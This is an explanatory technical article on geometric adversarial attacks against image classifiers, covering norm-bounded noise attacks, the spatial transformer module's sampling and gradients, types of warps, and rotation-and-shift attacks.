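# Spatial transformer networks as a way to generate geometric adversarial perturbations

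## Adversarial examples, and the difference between adding noise and moving pixels

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "panda". An adversarial example is a picture deliberately changed so that the classifier mislabels it while a person still sees the original content. In most research, the attacker adds faint noise, which makes pixels slightly lighter or darker but doesn't move anything. A geometric perturbation, also called a spatial perturbation, moves the content instead, for example by turning the picture a few degrees or bending it slightly. An attacker can compute such a perturbation with a spatial transformer, a differentiable image-warping module. Jaderberg and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to aid recognition, and attackers began using it about two years later.

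Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network return a label of their choosing, and found changes that were hard to see on every network they studied. On AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the average change was about 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Random noise is much less effective. Noise of standard deviation 1 made handwritten digits barely readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right, while adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size, and the attacker has to search for it.

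Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, define a picture $x'$ as an adversarial example for $x$ if the classifier $C$ gives it a different label, $C(x') \neq C(x)$, and it is visually similar to $x$. A computer can easily check the first condition, but the second depends on human perception. Nobody has an exact formula for that, so researchers use a measurable substitute. Geometric attacks are a separate subject largely because the usual substitute is a poor measure of similarity for them.

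Attacks differ in their goal and in the attacker's access to the model. A targeted attack tries to produce a specific wrong label chosen in advance, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Untargeted attacks are easier, so a success rate (the share of attacked inputs on which the model errs) is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of attack was used. An attacker with full access knows the network's architecture and weights and can compute how its output responds to each pixel. An attacker with query access can only submit images and see the outputs. An attacker with no access has to build adversarial examples on another model and hope they also work on the target. "White-box" reliably means full access, but the meaning of "black-box" varies. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) uses it to mean no knowledge of the classifier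 or its training data, while other papers also use it for query access.

### Noise under a limit

The standard attack has the additive form

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $x$ is the list of all pixel values, $\delta$ is a list of the same length that the attacker chooses, and $\varepsilon$ is the budget. The double bars stand for a norm, a rule that boils a long list of changes down to one number:

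$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p} .$$

To compute $\|\delta\|_p$, we raise the size of each change to the power $p$, add the results, and take the $p$-th root. With $p = 2$ this is the Euclidean norm, ordinary straight-line distance with one dimension per pixel value. As $p$ grows, the largest changes dominate the sum, and in the limit only the single largest one counts. This limit is the maximum norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, and a budget of $\varepsilon$ on it lets every pixel value change by up to $\varepsilon$. By convention, $p = 0$ gives the number of altered pixels, regardless of how much each changed. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built attacks for all three measures and declined to say which is best, since none perfectly measures similarity as humans perceive it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small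 Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes the phenomenon as a wrong answer at a very small $\|x - x'\|$.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justifies the maximum norm by the limited precision of digital images. These often store 8 bits per pixel value, so they discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range, and a classifier shouldn't react to differences that the format discards. Experimenters usually allow larger changes. A common limit for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, is 8/255, or about 0.03.

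Goodfellow and colleagues argue that changes as small as 0.03 matter because their effects add up. A linear unit multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average size $m$ and the attacker moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by $\varepsilon m n$. The limit on each input stays the same as pictures get larger, but the total change grows with $n$. A 32 by 32 colour picture has 3,072 values, so a change of 8/255 in each moves the sum by about $96m$, as much as moving 96 inputs of average weight across their whole range. Real networks are not linear, but they argue that they are linear enough for this to work.

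Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies the idea directly. The loss $L$ is the number that training makes small, a measure of how wrong the network is on the correct label $y$. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value and takes one full-sized step uphill:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

On handwritten digits with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, this single step made one network misclassify 89.4% of the pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

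Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and moves the picture back to the nearest allowed one whenever a step leaves the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They therefore conjectured that no other first-order attack (one that follows the gradient of the loss) would do much better within the same budget.

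The Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) turns the problem round. It fixes the wrong label $t$ and looks for the smallest change that produces it, by minimising

$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x + \delta),$$

where $f$ is zero or less exactly when the network answers $t$. The version of $f$ that worked best is based on the gap between the highest score of any other label and the score of $t$, and a search over $c$ settles how much weight that gap gets against the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner aimed this attack at defensive distillation, a defence which had reportedly cut attackers' success from 95% to 0.5%, and they succeeded on every image. A low success rate may only mean that the attack was weak.

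### Training on attacks, and attacks that carry over

The most successful defence of that period was adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and trains the network to label them correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

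In the inner part, the attacker looks for the worst $\delta$ in an allowed set $S$. In the outer part, the developer adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to keep the average loss on these worst cases low. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way, with PGD as the attacker and a limit of 8/255, classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly and 45.8% of pictures under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered pictures with ordinary training, so training against PGD lowered its accuracy on them. Networks trained instead on FGSM examples at large budgets showed no robustness to PGD.

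Any assurance from adversarial training covers only perturbations in the set $S$. Mądry and colleagues defined $S$ by a maximum-norm budget and left richer notions of similarity to future work, so geometric attacks fall outside $S$.

Adversarial examples often work on models that the attacker never touched, a property called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues observed it in 2013, though the error rates were uneven. Examples made for one small digit network caused 20.3% errors on an even smaller one, while examples made for the smaller network caused only 6.6% errors on the larger. Larger random noise caused no errors on either, so the size of the perturbations doesn't explain the effect. Transfer makes it possible to attack a model without access to it, by training a substitute and using examples made for that. Against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, PGD examples made on an independently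 trained copy were clearly weaker than those made on the network itself, and left it at 64.2% accuracy.

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single small perturbation $\delta$ can make a network misclassify most natural images when added to them, and that the same $\delta$ also works well on other networks. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) formally defines a universal perturbation as one that stays within a norm budget and changes the classifier's label on at least a chosen share of all images.

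### An edge that moves by one pixel

Everything described above measures similarity by subtracting one picture from the other, pixel by pixel. This is reasonable for noise, but a barely noticeable movement can produce large differences. If a grey-scale picture of 32 by 32 pixels has a black left half (0) and a white right half (1), shifting everything one pixel to the right turns one column of 32 pixels from white to black. Each of those pixels changes by 1.0, and the other 992 keep their values. Hardly anyone would notice the shift, but the largest change is about 32 times the limit of 8/255.

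If a picture consists of alternating black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifting it one pixel across the stripes swaps black and white everywhere. The result is as far from the original in pixel values as any picture can be, even though it still shows the same stripes.

| Change to a 32 × 32 grey-scale picture | Largest change | Euclidean norm | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 8/255 on every pixel | 0.03 | 1.0 | 1,024 |
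| Half black, half white: shift by one pixel | 1.0 | 5.7 | 32 |
| One-pixel stripes: shift by one pixel | 1.0 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Either picture: replace everything by mid-grey | 0.5 | 16 | 1,024 |

As the last row shows, raising the budget until shifts fit inside it doesn't solve the problem. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey, and so fool any classifier. A maximum-norm budget of 1.0, which is large enough to allow the harmless shift, therefore also allows the blank picture. A budget of 8/255 still lets the edge move slightly. If a pixel read at a fractional position takes the weighted average of its neighbours, a shift by a fraction $s$ of a pixel changes the pixels at the edge by $s$, so the budget allows a shift of about 0.03 pixels.

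Counting changed pixels isn't a reliable way to measure a shift either. Only 3% of pixels change in the half-and-half picture because it has large flat areas, but a one-pixel shift changes nearly every value in a photograph full of texture.

Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, point out a related fault of the Euclidean norm. They compare an object on a black background with two moved copies of it, one shifted slightly and the other shifted a long way and rotated. Neither copy overlaps the original, and the Euclidean distance is the same for both. Once there is no overlap, the distance no longer depends on how far the object has moved. A norm on pixel differences therefore does not measure the size of a warp, which builds a new picture by reading each of its pixels from a chosen position in the old one. Engstrom and colleagues note that closeness in a norm implies visual similarity,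 but the converse does not hold.

A geometric attack therefore starts from a different formula. For the pixel in column $u$ and row $v$,

$$x'(u, v) = x(u + \Delta u,\; v + \Delta v).$$

In a warp, each output pixel takes the input's value at a displaced position. The attacker chooses the displacements $\Delta u$ and $\Delta v$, and the budget on them is either a limit in pixels or degrees or a penalty on neighbours that move differently. A warp can also be written as additive noise, $x' - x$, but the two attacks can reach different images within their budgets. A warp can move a strong edge, which small noise cannot do, but it cannot change a patch of uniform sky, where every position has the same value.

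A noise budget of 8/255 in brightness and a warp budget of three pixels of displacement have no common unit, so a claim that warps are stronger or weaker than noise depends on how large the experimenter made each budget.

### From measurement to attack

As far as Engstrom and colleagues know, Fawzi and Frossard were the first to report that small rotations and shifts can fool neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues had mentioned "rotating x by a small angle" a year earlier, but they apparently meant rotating the list of pixel values as a vector in space, which does not turn the picture itself. To measure classifiers, Fawzi and Frossard searched outward from each original image through combinations of shift, rotation and rescaling, in steps of half a pixel, nine degrees and 0.1 in scale, until the label changed. The score is the length of the path to that point, calculated by adding up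 the small pixel differences between successive versions of the picture. This avoids the problem of comparing the original directly with a transformed image in which the object no longer overlaps its original position.

Fawzi and Frossard tested networks with one, two and three layers on CIFAR-10. Resistance to these transformations increased with depth. It rose strongly from two layers to three, although the error rate fell only from 25.0% to 22.7%, so accuracy is a poor guide to resistance. Even for the three-layer network, the transformed versions of images with average or lower resistance scores were hardly distinguishable from the originals. That is the researchers' own visual judgement, and a network with a 22.7% error rate is a weak basis for conclusions. They also trained a simpler kind of classifier on handwritten digits, and adding randomly transformed copies to the training data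 raised its resistance score by around 50%.

Their search needs only the classifier's predictions, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the transformation. This is manageable for a handful of parameters but infeasible for two per pixel, where the attacker needs gradients. In December 2017, Engstrom and colleagues used spatial transformers to obtain the gradient of the loss with respect to an angle and a shift. In January 2018, Xiao and colleagues used a separate displacement for each pixel. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) classifies both as attacks by "natural transformations". The name suits the first attack better, because a slightly tilted camera produces a rotation, while a displacement field fitted to one network's weights is unlikely to arise by accident.

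## The spatial transformer module and how an attacker uses it

An attacker who uses gradients to search for a warp needs a differentiable warping operation. Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015) described one, intended for recognition, in *Spatial Transformer Networks*. Their module has three parts. A localisation network takes the input picture and outputs a list of numbers, $\theta$, that describes a warp. A grid generator turns $\theta$ into a sampling grid, the list of input positions from which the output pixels take their values. A sampler then builds the new picture from the values at those positions. Only the localisation network has trainable weights. The grid generator and sampler are fixed formulas, which an attacker can use without the localisation network.

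### From parameters to positions

The localisation network can be any network whose last layer has one output per warp parameter. Jaderberg and colleagues initially set that layer's weights to zero and its constant terms to the parameters of the identity warp, so an untrained module passes every picture through unchanged. The input can be a picture, which has three colour channels, or a feature map, the grid of numbers that an inner layer of a network produces, which has many channels. The module warps all channels in the same way, so a picture's red, green and blue stay aligned.

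For an affine warp, which can shift, turn, scale and skew, $\theta$ has six numbers. The grid generator takes the position $(u, v)$ of each output pixel and computes the source position $(u_s, v_s)$ in the input:

$$u_s = \theta_{11}u + \theta_{12}v + \theta_{13}, \qquad v_s = \theta_{21}u + \theta_{22}v + \theta_{23}.$$

The six coefficients form a $2 \times 3$ matrix with one row for each equation. The identity warp has $\theta_{11} = \theta_{22} = 1$ and zeros elsewhere. The last column shifts the reading positions. A rotation by an angle $\varphi$ puts $\cos\varphi$ and $-\sin\varphi$ in the first row and $\sin\varphi$ and $\cos\varphi$ in the second.

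These coordinates are normalised to run from −1 to 1 across the picture, whatever its size. In a picture 32 pixels wide, a shift of three pixels is 6/32, or 0.1875. If the picture isn't square, the horizontal and vertical units differ in length, so a rotation matrix also skews the picture unless the attacker corrects for the difference.

According to the documentation of *torch.nn.functional.grid_sample*, the sampler in the widely used deep-learning library PyTorch, the coordinates −1 and 1 can refer to either the centres of the corner pixels or their outer corners. The default changed from centres to corners after version 1.2.0. If an experimenter builds the identity grid using centres but the sampler reads it using corners, the outermost positions land half a pixel outside the outermost pixel centres. Even a zero warp then resamples the image, and someone could mistake the resulting change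 for the effect of an attack.

The grid generator maps from output to input, so that each output pixel has exactly one position to read. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2018) give this as their reason for using the backward mapping in *Hierarchical Spatial Transformer Network*. A forward mapping, from input to output, can leave gaps. If we used one to enlarge a 32 by 32 picture to twice its size while keeping the frame, the central 16 by 16 pixels would spread over the whole frame, and their 256 values would leave three quarters of the 1,024 output pixels empty. In a reduction, several input pixels would land on the same output pixel. Li, Cai and colleagues (2017) needed a forward mapping in *Dense Transformer Networks* to put features back where they came from after a warp, and they had to design a separate sampler for it.

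The image content therefore changes in the opposite way to the sampling grid. A positive $\theta_{13}$ moves the sampling points to the right, so the content moves to the left. Scaling the grid by one half makes it cover a smaller part of the input, so the content appears larger.

### Reading between the pixels

The source positions rarely fall exactly on a pixel. The simplest remedy is to copy the nearest pixel, but then a tiny change in position usually changes nothing and occasionally makes the value jump. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient search learns nothing from it. Jaderberg and colleagues used bilinear sampling instead:

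$$x'(u,v) = \sum_{n}\sum_{m} x_{nm}\, \max(0,\, 1-|u_s-m|)\, \max(0,\, 1-|v_s-n|).$$

Here $x_{nm}$ is the input pixel in row $n$ and column $m$. The formula uses pixel coordinates, so the normalised coordinates need converting first. Each pixel's weight is largest when the reading position lies on it and falls to zero one pixel away. The double sum runs over the whole picture, but at most four pixels contribute.

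Call those four $A$ and $B$ in the upper row and $C$ and $D$ in the lower, and let $a$ and $b$ be the fractions of a pixel by which the position lies to the right of $A$ and below it. The formula becomes

$$x' = (1-a)(1-b)A + a(1-b)B + (1-a)b\,C + ab\,D.$$

The reading point divides the square between the four pixels into four rectangles. Li and colleagues point out that each pixel's weight is the area of the rectangle opposite it.

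Suppose the upper pixels have brightness 20 and 60 and the lower ones 100 and 180, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The module reads a quarter of the way across and halfway down, so $a = 0.25$ and $b = 0.5$. A quarter of the way from 20 to 60 is 30, and a quarter of the way from 100 to 180 is 120. The output pixel's value is halfway between 30 and 120, which is 75.

### The slope an attacker follows

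Now move the reading position slightly to the right. In the upper row, brightness rises by 40 per pixel, and in the lower row by 80. The position lies halfway between the rows, so the value rises by 60 per pixel. Downwards, brightness rises by 80 on the left and by 120 on the right, and a quarter of the way across this makes 90 per pixel. In symbols,

$$\frac{\partial x'}{\partial u_s} = (1-b)(B-A) + b(D-C), \qquad \frac{\partial x'}{\partial v_s} = (1-a)(C-A) + a(D-B).$$

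The slope consists of differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is zero in a patch of even colour and large on a sharp edge. If the attacker moves the position by a tenth of a pixel in both directions, the slopes give a predicted rise of 6 + 9 = 15, from 75 to 90, while the exact new value is 90.4. For small movements, a warp therefore acts like additive noise whose size at each pixel is the local slope times the displacement. Shu and colleagues use the same approximation and warn that it fails for large displacements.

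The rest is the chain rule. For any parameter $\theta_k$ of the warp and a loss $L$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_k} = \sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'(u,v)} \left( \frac{\partial x'}{\partial u_s}\frac{\partial u_s}{\partial \theta_k} + \frac{\partial x'}{\partial v_s}\frac{\partial v_s}{\partial \theta_k} \right),$$

with a further sum over the colour channels. The first factor is the gradient that FGSM and PGD already use, the response of the loss to each pixel value. If the loss rises by 0.002 for each unit of brightness in the example pixel, it rises at a rate of 0.12 per pixel of movement to the right and 0.18 per pixel of movement down. The remaining factors depend on the kind of warp. For a small rotation about the centre, $u_s$ changes by $-v$ and $v_s$ by $u$ per radian, so pixels far from the centre count for more.

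Jaderberg and colleagues call the derivative of the sampler a sub-gradient, because at some positions an ordinary one doesn't exist. Take a row of pixels with values 20, 60 and 50. Just to the left of the middle pixel the slope is +40, and just to the right it is −10. The value itself doesn't jump at the pixel, but the slope does, so the software has to choose one. Their general formula for the slope is

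$$\frac{\partial x'}{\partial u_s} = \sum_{n}\sum_{m} x_{nm} \max(0, 1-|v_s-n|) \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |m-u_s| \ge 1 \\ 1 & \text{if } m \ge u_s \\ -1 & \text{if } m < u_s. \end{cases}$$

Between pixels, the formula agrees with the differences above. But when $u_s$ is exactly on the middle pixel, the formula as written drops both neighbours and gives 60, which is the pixel's brightness and not the slope on either side. A sampler that rounds the position down to find the left-hand pixel and then differentiates the weighted average gives −10. This matters because an attack that starts from the unwarped picture starts with every position exactly on a pixel. Starting from a small random warp avoids the problem.

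A more serious limit is that the slope depends on only a small part of the picture. In a row of one-pixel stripes, the slope changes sign at every pixel, so it can't be used to predict the effect of moving three pixels. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation*, measured how this affects image alignment, where the task is to recover a known warp by gradient descent. Their replacement for bilinear sampling reads eight random points around each position, fits a plane to the values and uses the plane's slope. In 80 trials with random rotations, shifts and changes of scale, bilinear sampling did clearly worse than the replacement even at full output resolution, and it failed on all three of their datasets when the output was eight times smaller. The replacement ran at 67% of the speed of bilinear sampling when computing the picture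 and at 40% when computing gradients.

Jiang and colleagues studied alignment error, not the loss of a classifier under attack. But a gradient attack uses the same sampler, so its failure to find a harmful three-pixel shift does not show that none exists.

### How many numbers describe a warp

Jaderberg and colleagues require only that the source positions be differentiable in $\theta$, so the grid generator can produce many kinds of warp. These warps differ mainly in how many parameters the attacker can choose.

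| Warp | Free parameters | What happens to straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation plus shift | 3 | Stay straight, and lengths and angles don't change |
| Affine | 6 | Stay straight, and parallel lines stay parallel |
| Projective | 8 | Stay straight, but parallel lines can converge |
| Thin-plate spline | 2 per control point (18 for a 3 × 3 grid) | Bend smoothly |
| Displacement field | 2 per pixel (2,048 for a 32 × 32 picture) | Can bend or break up anywhere |

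A projective warp makes a flat picture look as if it were seen from an angle. It divides both coordinates by a third expression that varies across the picture, which makes the far side smaller. The positions of the four corners determine the whole warp, so eight numbers specify it, two coordinates for each corner.

A thin-plate spline works like a bendable sheet fixed at a few control points. Li and colleagues, who noticed that the original paper names this warp without giving its details, set out the calculation. $K$ control points lie on a regular grid in the output, and each has a partner in the input that is free to move. The horizontal source position of any pixel is

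$$u_s = c_0 + c_1 u + c_2 v + \sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j\, d_j^2 \ln d_j^2,$$

where $d_j$ is the distance from $(u, v)$ to the $j$-th control point. The vertical position has the same form with its own coefficients. The first three terms are an ordinary affine warp, and the sum adds the bending. A system of linear equations determines the coefficients, so that each control point reads exactly from its partner. For each direction there are $K + 3$ coefficients and three side conditions on the $w_j$, which leaves $K$ free numbers, or $2K$ for both directions. The matrix of the system depends only on the fixed grid, so the source positions are linear in the coordinates of the movable points and their derivatives are constant.

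*SRAW-Attack* (2026) attacks radar image classifiers by using the loss to optimise this warp instead of additive noise. The warp has few parameters, which keeps the deformation smooth and, according to the paper, makes the optimisation more stable.

With a displacement field, each pixel reads from its own position instead of one computed from a shared formula. *Spatio-Temporal Video Autoencoder with Differentiable Memory* (Pătrăucean, Handa and Cipolla, 2015), published the same year as the spatial transformer, modified the grid generator in this way to predict the next frame of a video by moving the pixels of the current one. The modified generator takes a horizontal and a vertical shift for each pixel, and a smoothness penalty in the loss discourages differences between the shifts of neighbouring pixels. An attacker who wants a displacement field can reuse both the generator and the penalty,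 and replace only the frame-prediction objective.

Every affine warp is also a displacement field. Shu and colleagues convert an affine warp into a displacement field by subtracting the identity matrix, since the displacement is the source position minus the output position. The displacement field is therefore the most flexible warp in the table, but it has fewer free numbers than additive noise on a colour picture. Noise on a 32 by 32 picture has 3,072 free numbers because it can change red, green and blue separately.

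A more flexible transformation makes the attack easier because the chain rule sums the contributions of all pixels that share a parameter. If half the pixels would raise the loss by sampling further right and the other half by sampling further left, their contributions to the gradient of a common shift cancel. In a displacement field, each pixel can move along its own gradient. An attacker with three parameters has to find a single movement of the whole image that raises the loss, which is harder.

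Warps with more parameters don't always make an attack stronger, at least when the warp only helps to compute additive noise. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) warps the picture at random while computing the noise, so that the noise depends less on one particular model. With projective warps, the noise fooled models it was not made for in 80.7% of cases on average. With an 18-parameter spline, the best result over a range of displacement limits was below 75%. The paper's explanation is that bending destroys the structure of objects and makes the gradients unreliable. The result doesn't show which warp works better as the perturbation itself, because the attacker then chooses the warp deliberately, and destroying structure may be what fools the classifier.

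### A warp also changes pixel values

A shift by a whole number of pixels copies values without altering them. Almost any other warp has to average neighbouring pixels, which blurs the picture. If we shift the earlier picture of alternating black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, by half a pixel across the stripes, every reading position lies midway between black and white, and the whole picture turns a uniform grey. A shift of one full pixel moves the picture further but keeps the stripes sharp.

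Few photographs have such regular fine detail, but any texture at the scale of single pixels loses detail in the same way. If a classifier fails on a slightly warped picture, the cause may be that the pixels moved or that detail was lost. An experimenter can separate these causes by testing shifts of whole pixels, or by blurring the original by a similar amount without moving it.

Repeated warping also accumulates blur. A white pixel on a black background, shifted by half a pixel and then back, becomes three pixels with values 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. A multi-step attack should therefore warp the original picture at each step instead of the previous step's result. In *Inverse Compositional Spatial Transformer Networks*, Lin and Lucey (2016) do this for spatial transformers in series by multiplying the matrices of successive warps and applying the product once to the original picture. They did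 so mainly to avoid losing content at the borders, which a later warp can't recover from an already warped picture. *DeSTNet* (2018) notes that repeated resampling also lowers image quality.

Bilinear sampling always gives values within the range of the pixels it averages. Bicubic sampling, which *SRAW-Attack* uses, fits smoother curves through more pixels and, according to PyTorch's documentation, can overshoot, giving values below 0 or above 255. An attacker who uses it has to clip these values to the allowed range.

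Shrinking an image causes aliasing, in which fine patterns turn into false coarse ones. If the output is four times smaller in each direction, neighbouring output pixels come from input positions four pixels apart. Each output value then represents a 4 by 4 block of the input but depends on at most four of its 16 pixels. Jaderberg and colleagues mention this as a limit of samplers with a small fixed reach. Aliasing hardly matters for attacks that only rotate or slightly shift an image, but it can matter for flexible warps, which can shrink one region a lot.

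Near the borders, the grid may include positions outside the picture, which have no pixel values. PyTorch's sampler can fill them with zeros (normally black), the nearest border value, or a mirror image of the content inside. Zeros are the default. A diagonal shift of three pixels in a 32 by 32 picture leaves 183 of the 1,024 output pixels, or 18%, to be filled this way. Engstrom and colleagues filled such gaps with black in their rotation attacks, so the classifier may be responding partly to a black frame that the original picture did not have.

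The same problem arises outside the study of attacks. *Local Descriptors Optimized for Average Precision* (2018) uses spatial transformers to align 42 by 42 pixel patches, and found that zero filling created artificial edges that could disturb the alignment. Repeating the border pixels removed these edges. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025), which warps images while computing additive noise, fills by reflection to avoid black areas. Both methods fill the gaps with invented content, but it is less noticeable than a black wedge.

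Content can also be missing inside the picture. When an object moves, it uncovers background that the original picture doesn't show, and no filling rule can recover it. The sampler can only reuse what is in the picture, so it repeats or stretches something nearby. When Pătrăucean and colleagues warped film frames with the true motion of every pixel, the average error was only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, but artefacts appeared near the boundaries of objects.

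### From undoing distortion to causing it

When the module is used for recognition, as Jaderberg and colleagues intended, the localisation network trains together with the classifier that follows it, using only image labels and no examples of correct warps. The gradient of the classifier's loss passes back through the sampler and the grid into the localisation network's weights. If turning a tilted digit upright lowers the loss, the network learns to output that rotation.

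One test placed handwritten digits from the MNIST collection at random positions in 60 by 60 pixel pictures, among fragments of other digits. An ordinary convolutional network misread 3.5% of the digits, while a network of about the same total size with a spatial transformer in front misread 1.7%. The gain was larger for a network without convolutions, which has no built-in tolerance of shifts, and its error fell from 13.2% to 2.0%.

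An attacker keeps the same chain of derivatives and reverses the goal. The classifier's weights stay fixed, and the attacker adjusts the warp to raise the loss on the correct label $y$:

$$\max_{\theta \in \Theta} \; L\big(T(x; \theta),\, y\big).$$

$T(x;\theta)$ is the warped image, and $\Theta$ is the set of warps within the budget. For a targeted attack, the attacker instead lowers the loss on the chosen wrong label. This requires no change to the grid generator or the sampler.

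The budget matters more in an attack than in ordinary training. *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* (2025) reports that even in ordinary training, a spatial transformer without explicit limits can collapse the image into a line. With an affine matrix, this happens if $\theta_{21}$ and $\theta_{22}$ are both zero, because every output pixel then reads from the same row. In training, the collapse is an accident that usually lowers accuracy. An attacker who only wants a high loss can easily get one this way, but the result is worthless because a person can't recognise the picture either. The paper proposes separate limits on angle, scale and other quantities, which is also the natural way to write a budget for an attack with few parameters.

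Attackers have used the module in three ways. In the simplest, they drop the localisation network and solve for $\theta$ separately for each image. They can then run PGD on the few parameters in $\theta$ instead of on the pixel values, as Engstrom and colleagues did with one angle and two shifts.

With a displacement field, as in the attack by Xiao and colleagues, the attacker solves for two numbers per pixel. Limiting the range of each number separately isn't enough, because neighbouring pixels could still move in opposite directions and break up the picture. The attacker therefore needs a smoothness penalty or some other constraint that links neighbouring pixels.

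An attacker can also keep a network that outputs the warp and train it on many pictures to raise the victim's loss. Training takes a lot of computation, but afterwards the attacker can warp a new picture with a single pass through the network, without a search or access to the victim's gradients. The network can also output the same warp for every picture, as in GUAP, a later attack that combines such a warp with noise. However, a network trained to do well on average may not find the best warp for a particular picture.

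### A transformer trained against a detector

Some months before the attacks of Engstrom and Xiao, Wang, Shrivastava and Gupta (2017) trained a network to produce harmful warps, which they called the Adversarial Spatial Transformer Network. *A-Fast-RCNN* used it to improve an object detector, a program that finds objects in a picture and draws a box around each. They argued that some deformations are so rare that even a large collection of photographs contains few examples, and that the network could generate these hard cases while the detector was being trained.

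The detector, Fast R-CNN, computes a feature map for the whole picture and cuts out a small block of features for each candidate region. In the smaller of the two detectors tested with the transformer, this block had 6 by 6 positions and 256 channels. The adversarial network takes the block, outputs rotation angles and rotates the features with a standard grid generator and sampler. It is trained to make the detector mistake an object for background. The detector trains at the same time on the rotated features, with the original labels, so each network adapts to the other. One of the two pictures in every training batch stays unmodified to keep the detector from specialising in distorted features.

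Without a limit on rotation, the adversary learned the trivial solution of turning objects upside down, which is usually the most effective rotation. Wang and colleagues therefore limited the angle to 10 degrees in either direction. With a single angle for all channels, the network still often produced the largest angle allowed, so they split the channels into four blocks, each with its own angle. Channels respond to different visual features, so rotating them separately is roughly like rotating the parts of an object in different directions.

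On the PASCAL VOC 2007 test, mean average precision (a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects without false alarms) rose modestly, from 57.0 to 58.1 with the smaller detector and from 69.1 to 69.9 with the larger one. The 2.3-point improvement in the paper's abstract comes from the full system, which also includes a second adversary that hides parts of objects. With the larger detector and the transformer alone, the score for bottles rose from 37.6 to 45.2, while that for boats fell from 59.9 to 53.1.

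Random changes of rotation, scale and proportions during training gave 57.3 and 68.6, so the learned warps did better by 0.8 and 1.3 points. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing angles adversarially, because the random changes acted on the candidate regions and included more than rotation. Random angles for the same four blocks of features would have been a closer control. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of joint training separately only for the adversary that hides parts, not for the transformer. The detector scored 58.5 when that adversary trained along with it and 57.5 when they froze the adversary.

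The adversary in A-Fast-RCNN is used only during training, and it warps feature maps rather than images. On a 6 by 6 grid, a 10-degree rotation moves the corner positions by about 0.6 of a cell, so the sampler mixes neighbouring features considerably, and the four blocks no longer line up. There may be no photograph that would produce such features. An adversarial example has to be an image that a person can judge, and this method produces no altered image. A-Fast-RCNN therefore shows that a network can learn to output warps that degrade another network's performance, but it is not evidence about attacks on images.

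## Rotations and shifts: attacks with a handful of parameters

Engstrom and colleagues used the spatial transformer to attack the picture itself, with only one angle and two shifts to choose. They rotate the picture by an angle $\theta$ about its centre and then shift it, so that content at position $(u, v)$, measured from the centre, moves to $(u', v')$:

$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v.$$

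The attacker then maximises the loss as before, but over these three numbers only:

$$\max_{\delta u,\, \delta v,\, \theta} \; L\big(T(x; \delta u, \delta v, \theta),\, y\big).$$

The rotation can be at most 30 degrees in either direction, and each shift at most roughly 10% of the picture's size. The shift limit is 3 pixels for MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and 24 pixels for 299-pixel-wide pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A 30-degree rotation is easy to see, so the attack relies on people still recognising the object rather than missing the change.

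### Three ways to search

The first-order attack runs PGD on three parameters: the rotation angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts. It starts from random values and uses gradients computed through the spatial transformer. Engstrom and colleagues allowed 200 steps, with a step size of 1% of each parameter's range.

Grid search, which is unrelated to the sampling grid, uses no gradients. The attacker tries 5 evenly spaced values for each shift and 31 for the angle, and succeeds if any of the 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 combinations produces a wrong label. On CIFAR-10, neighbouring values are 1.5 pixels or 2 degrees apart. The model can also misclassify images transformed by values between these, so accuracy under grid search is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy.

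The third attack, worst-of-$k$, draws $k$ random combinations and keeps the one on which the network does worst. With $k = 1$ it is a random warp, and as $k$ grows it approaches an exhaustive search. The experiments used $k = 10$.

Only the first-order attack needs the network's weights. Query access is enough for the other two, and the attacker can choose all the warps before seeing any of the network's outputs.

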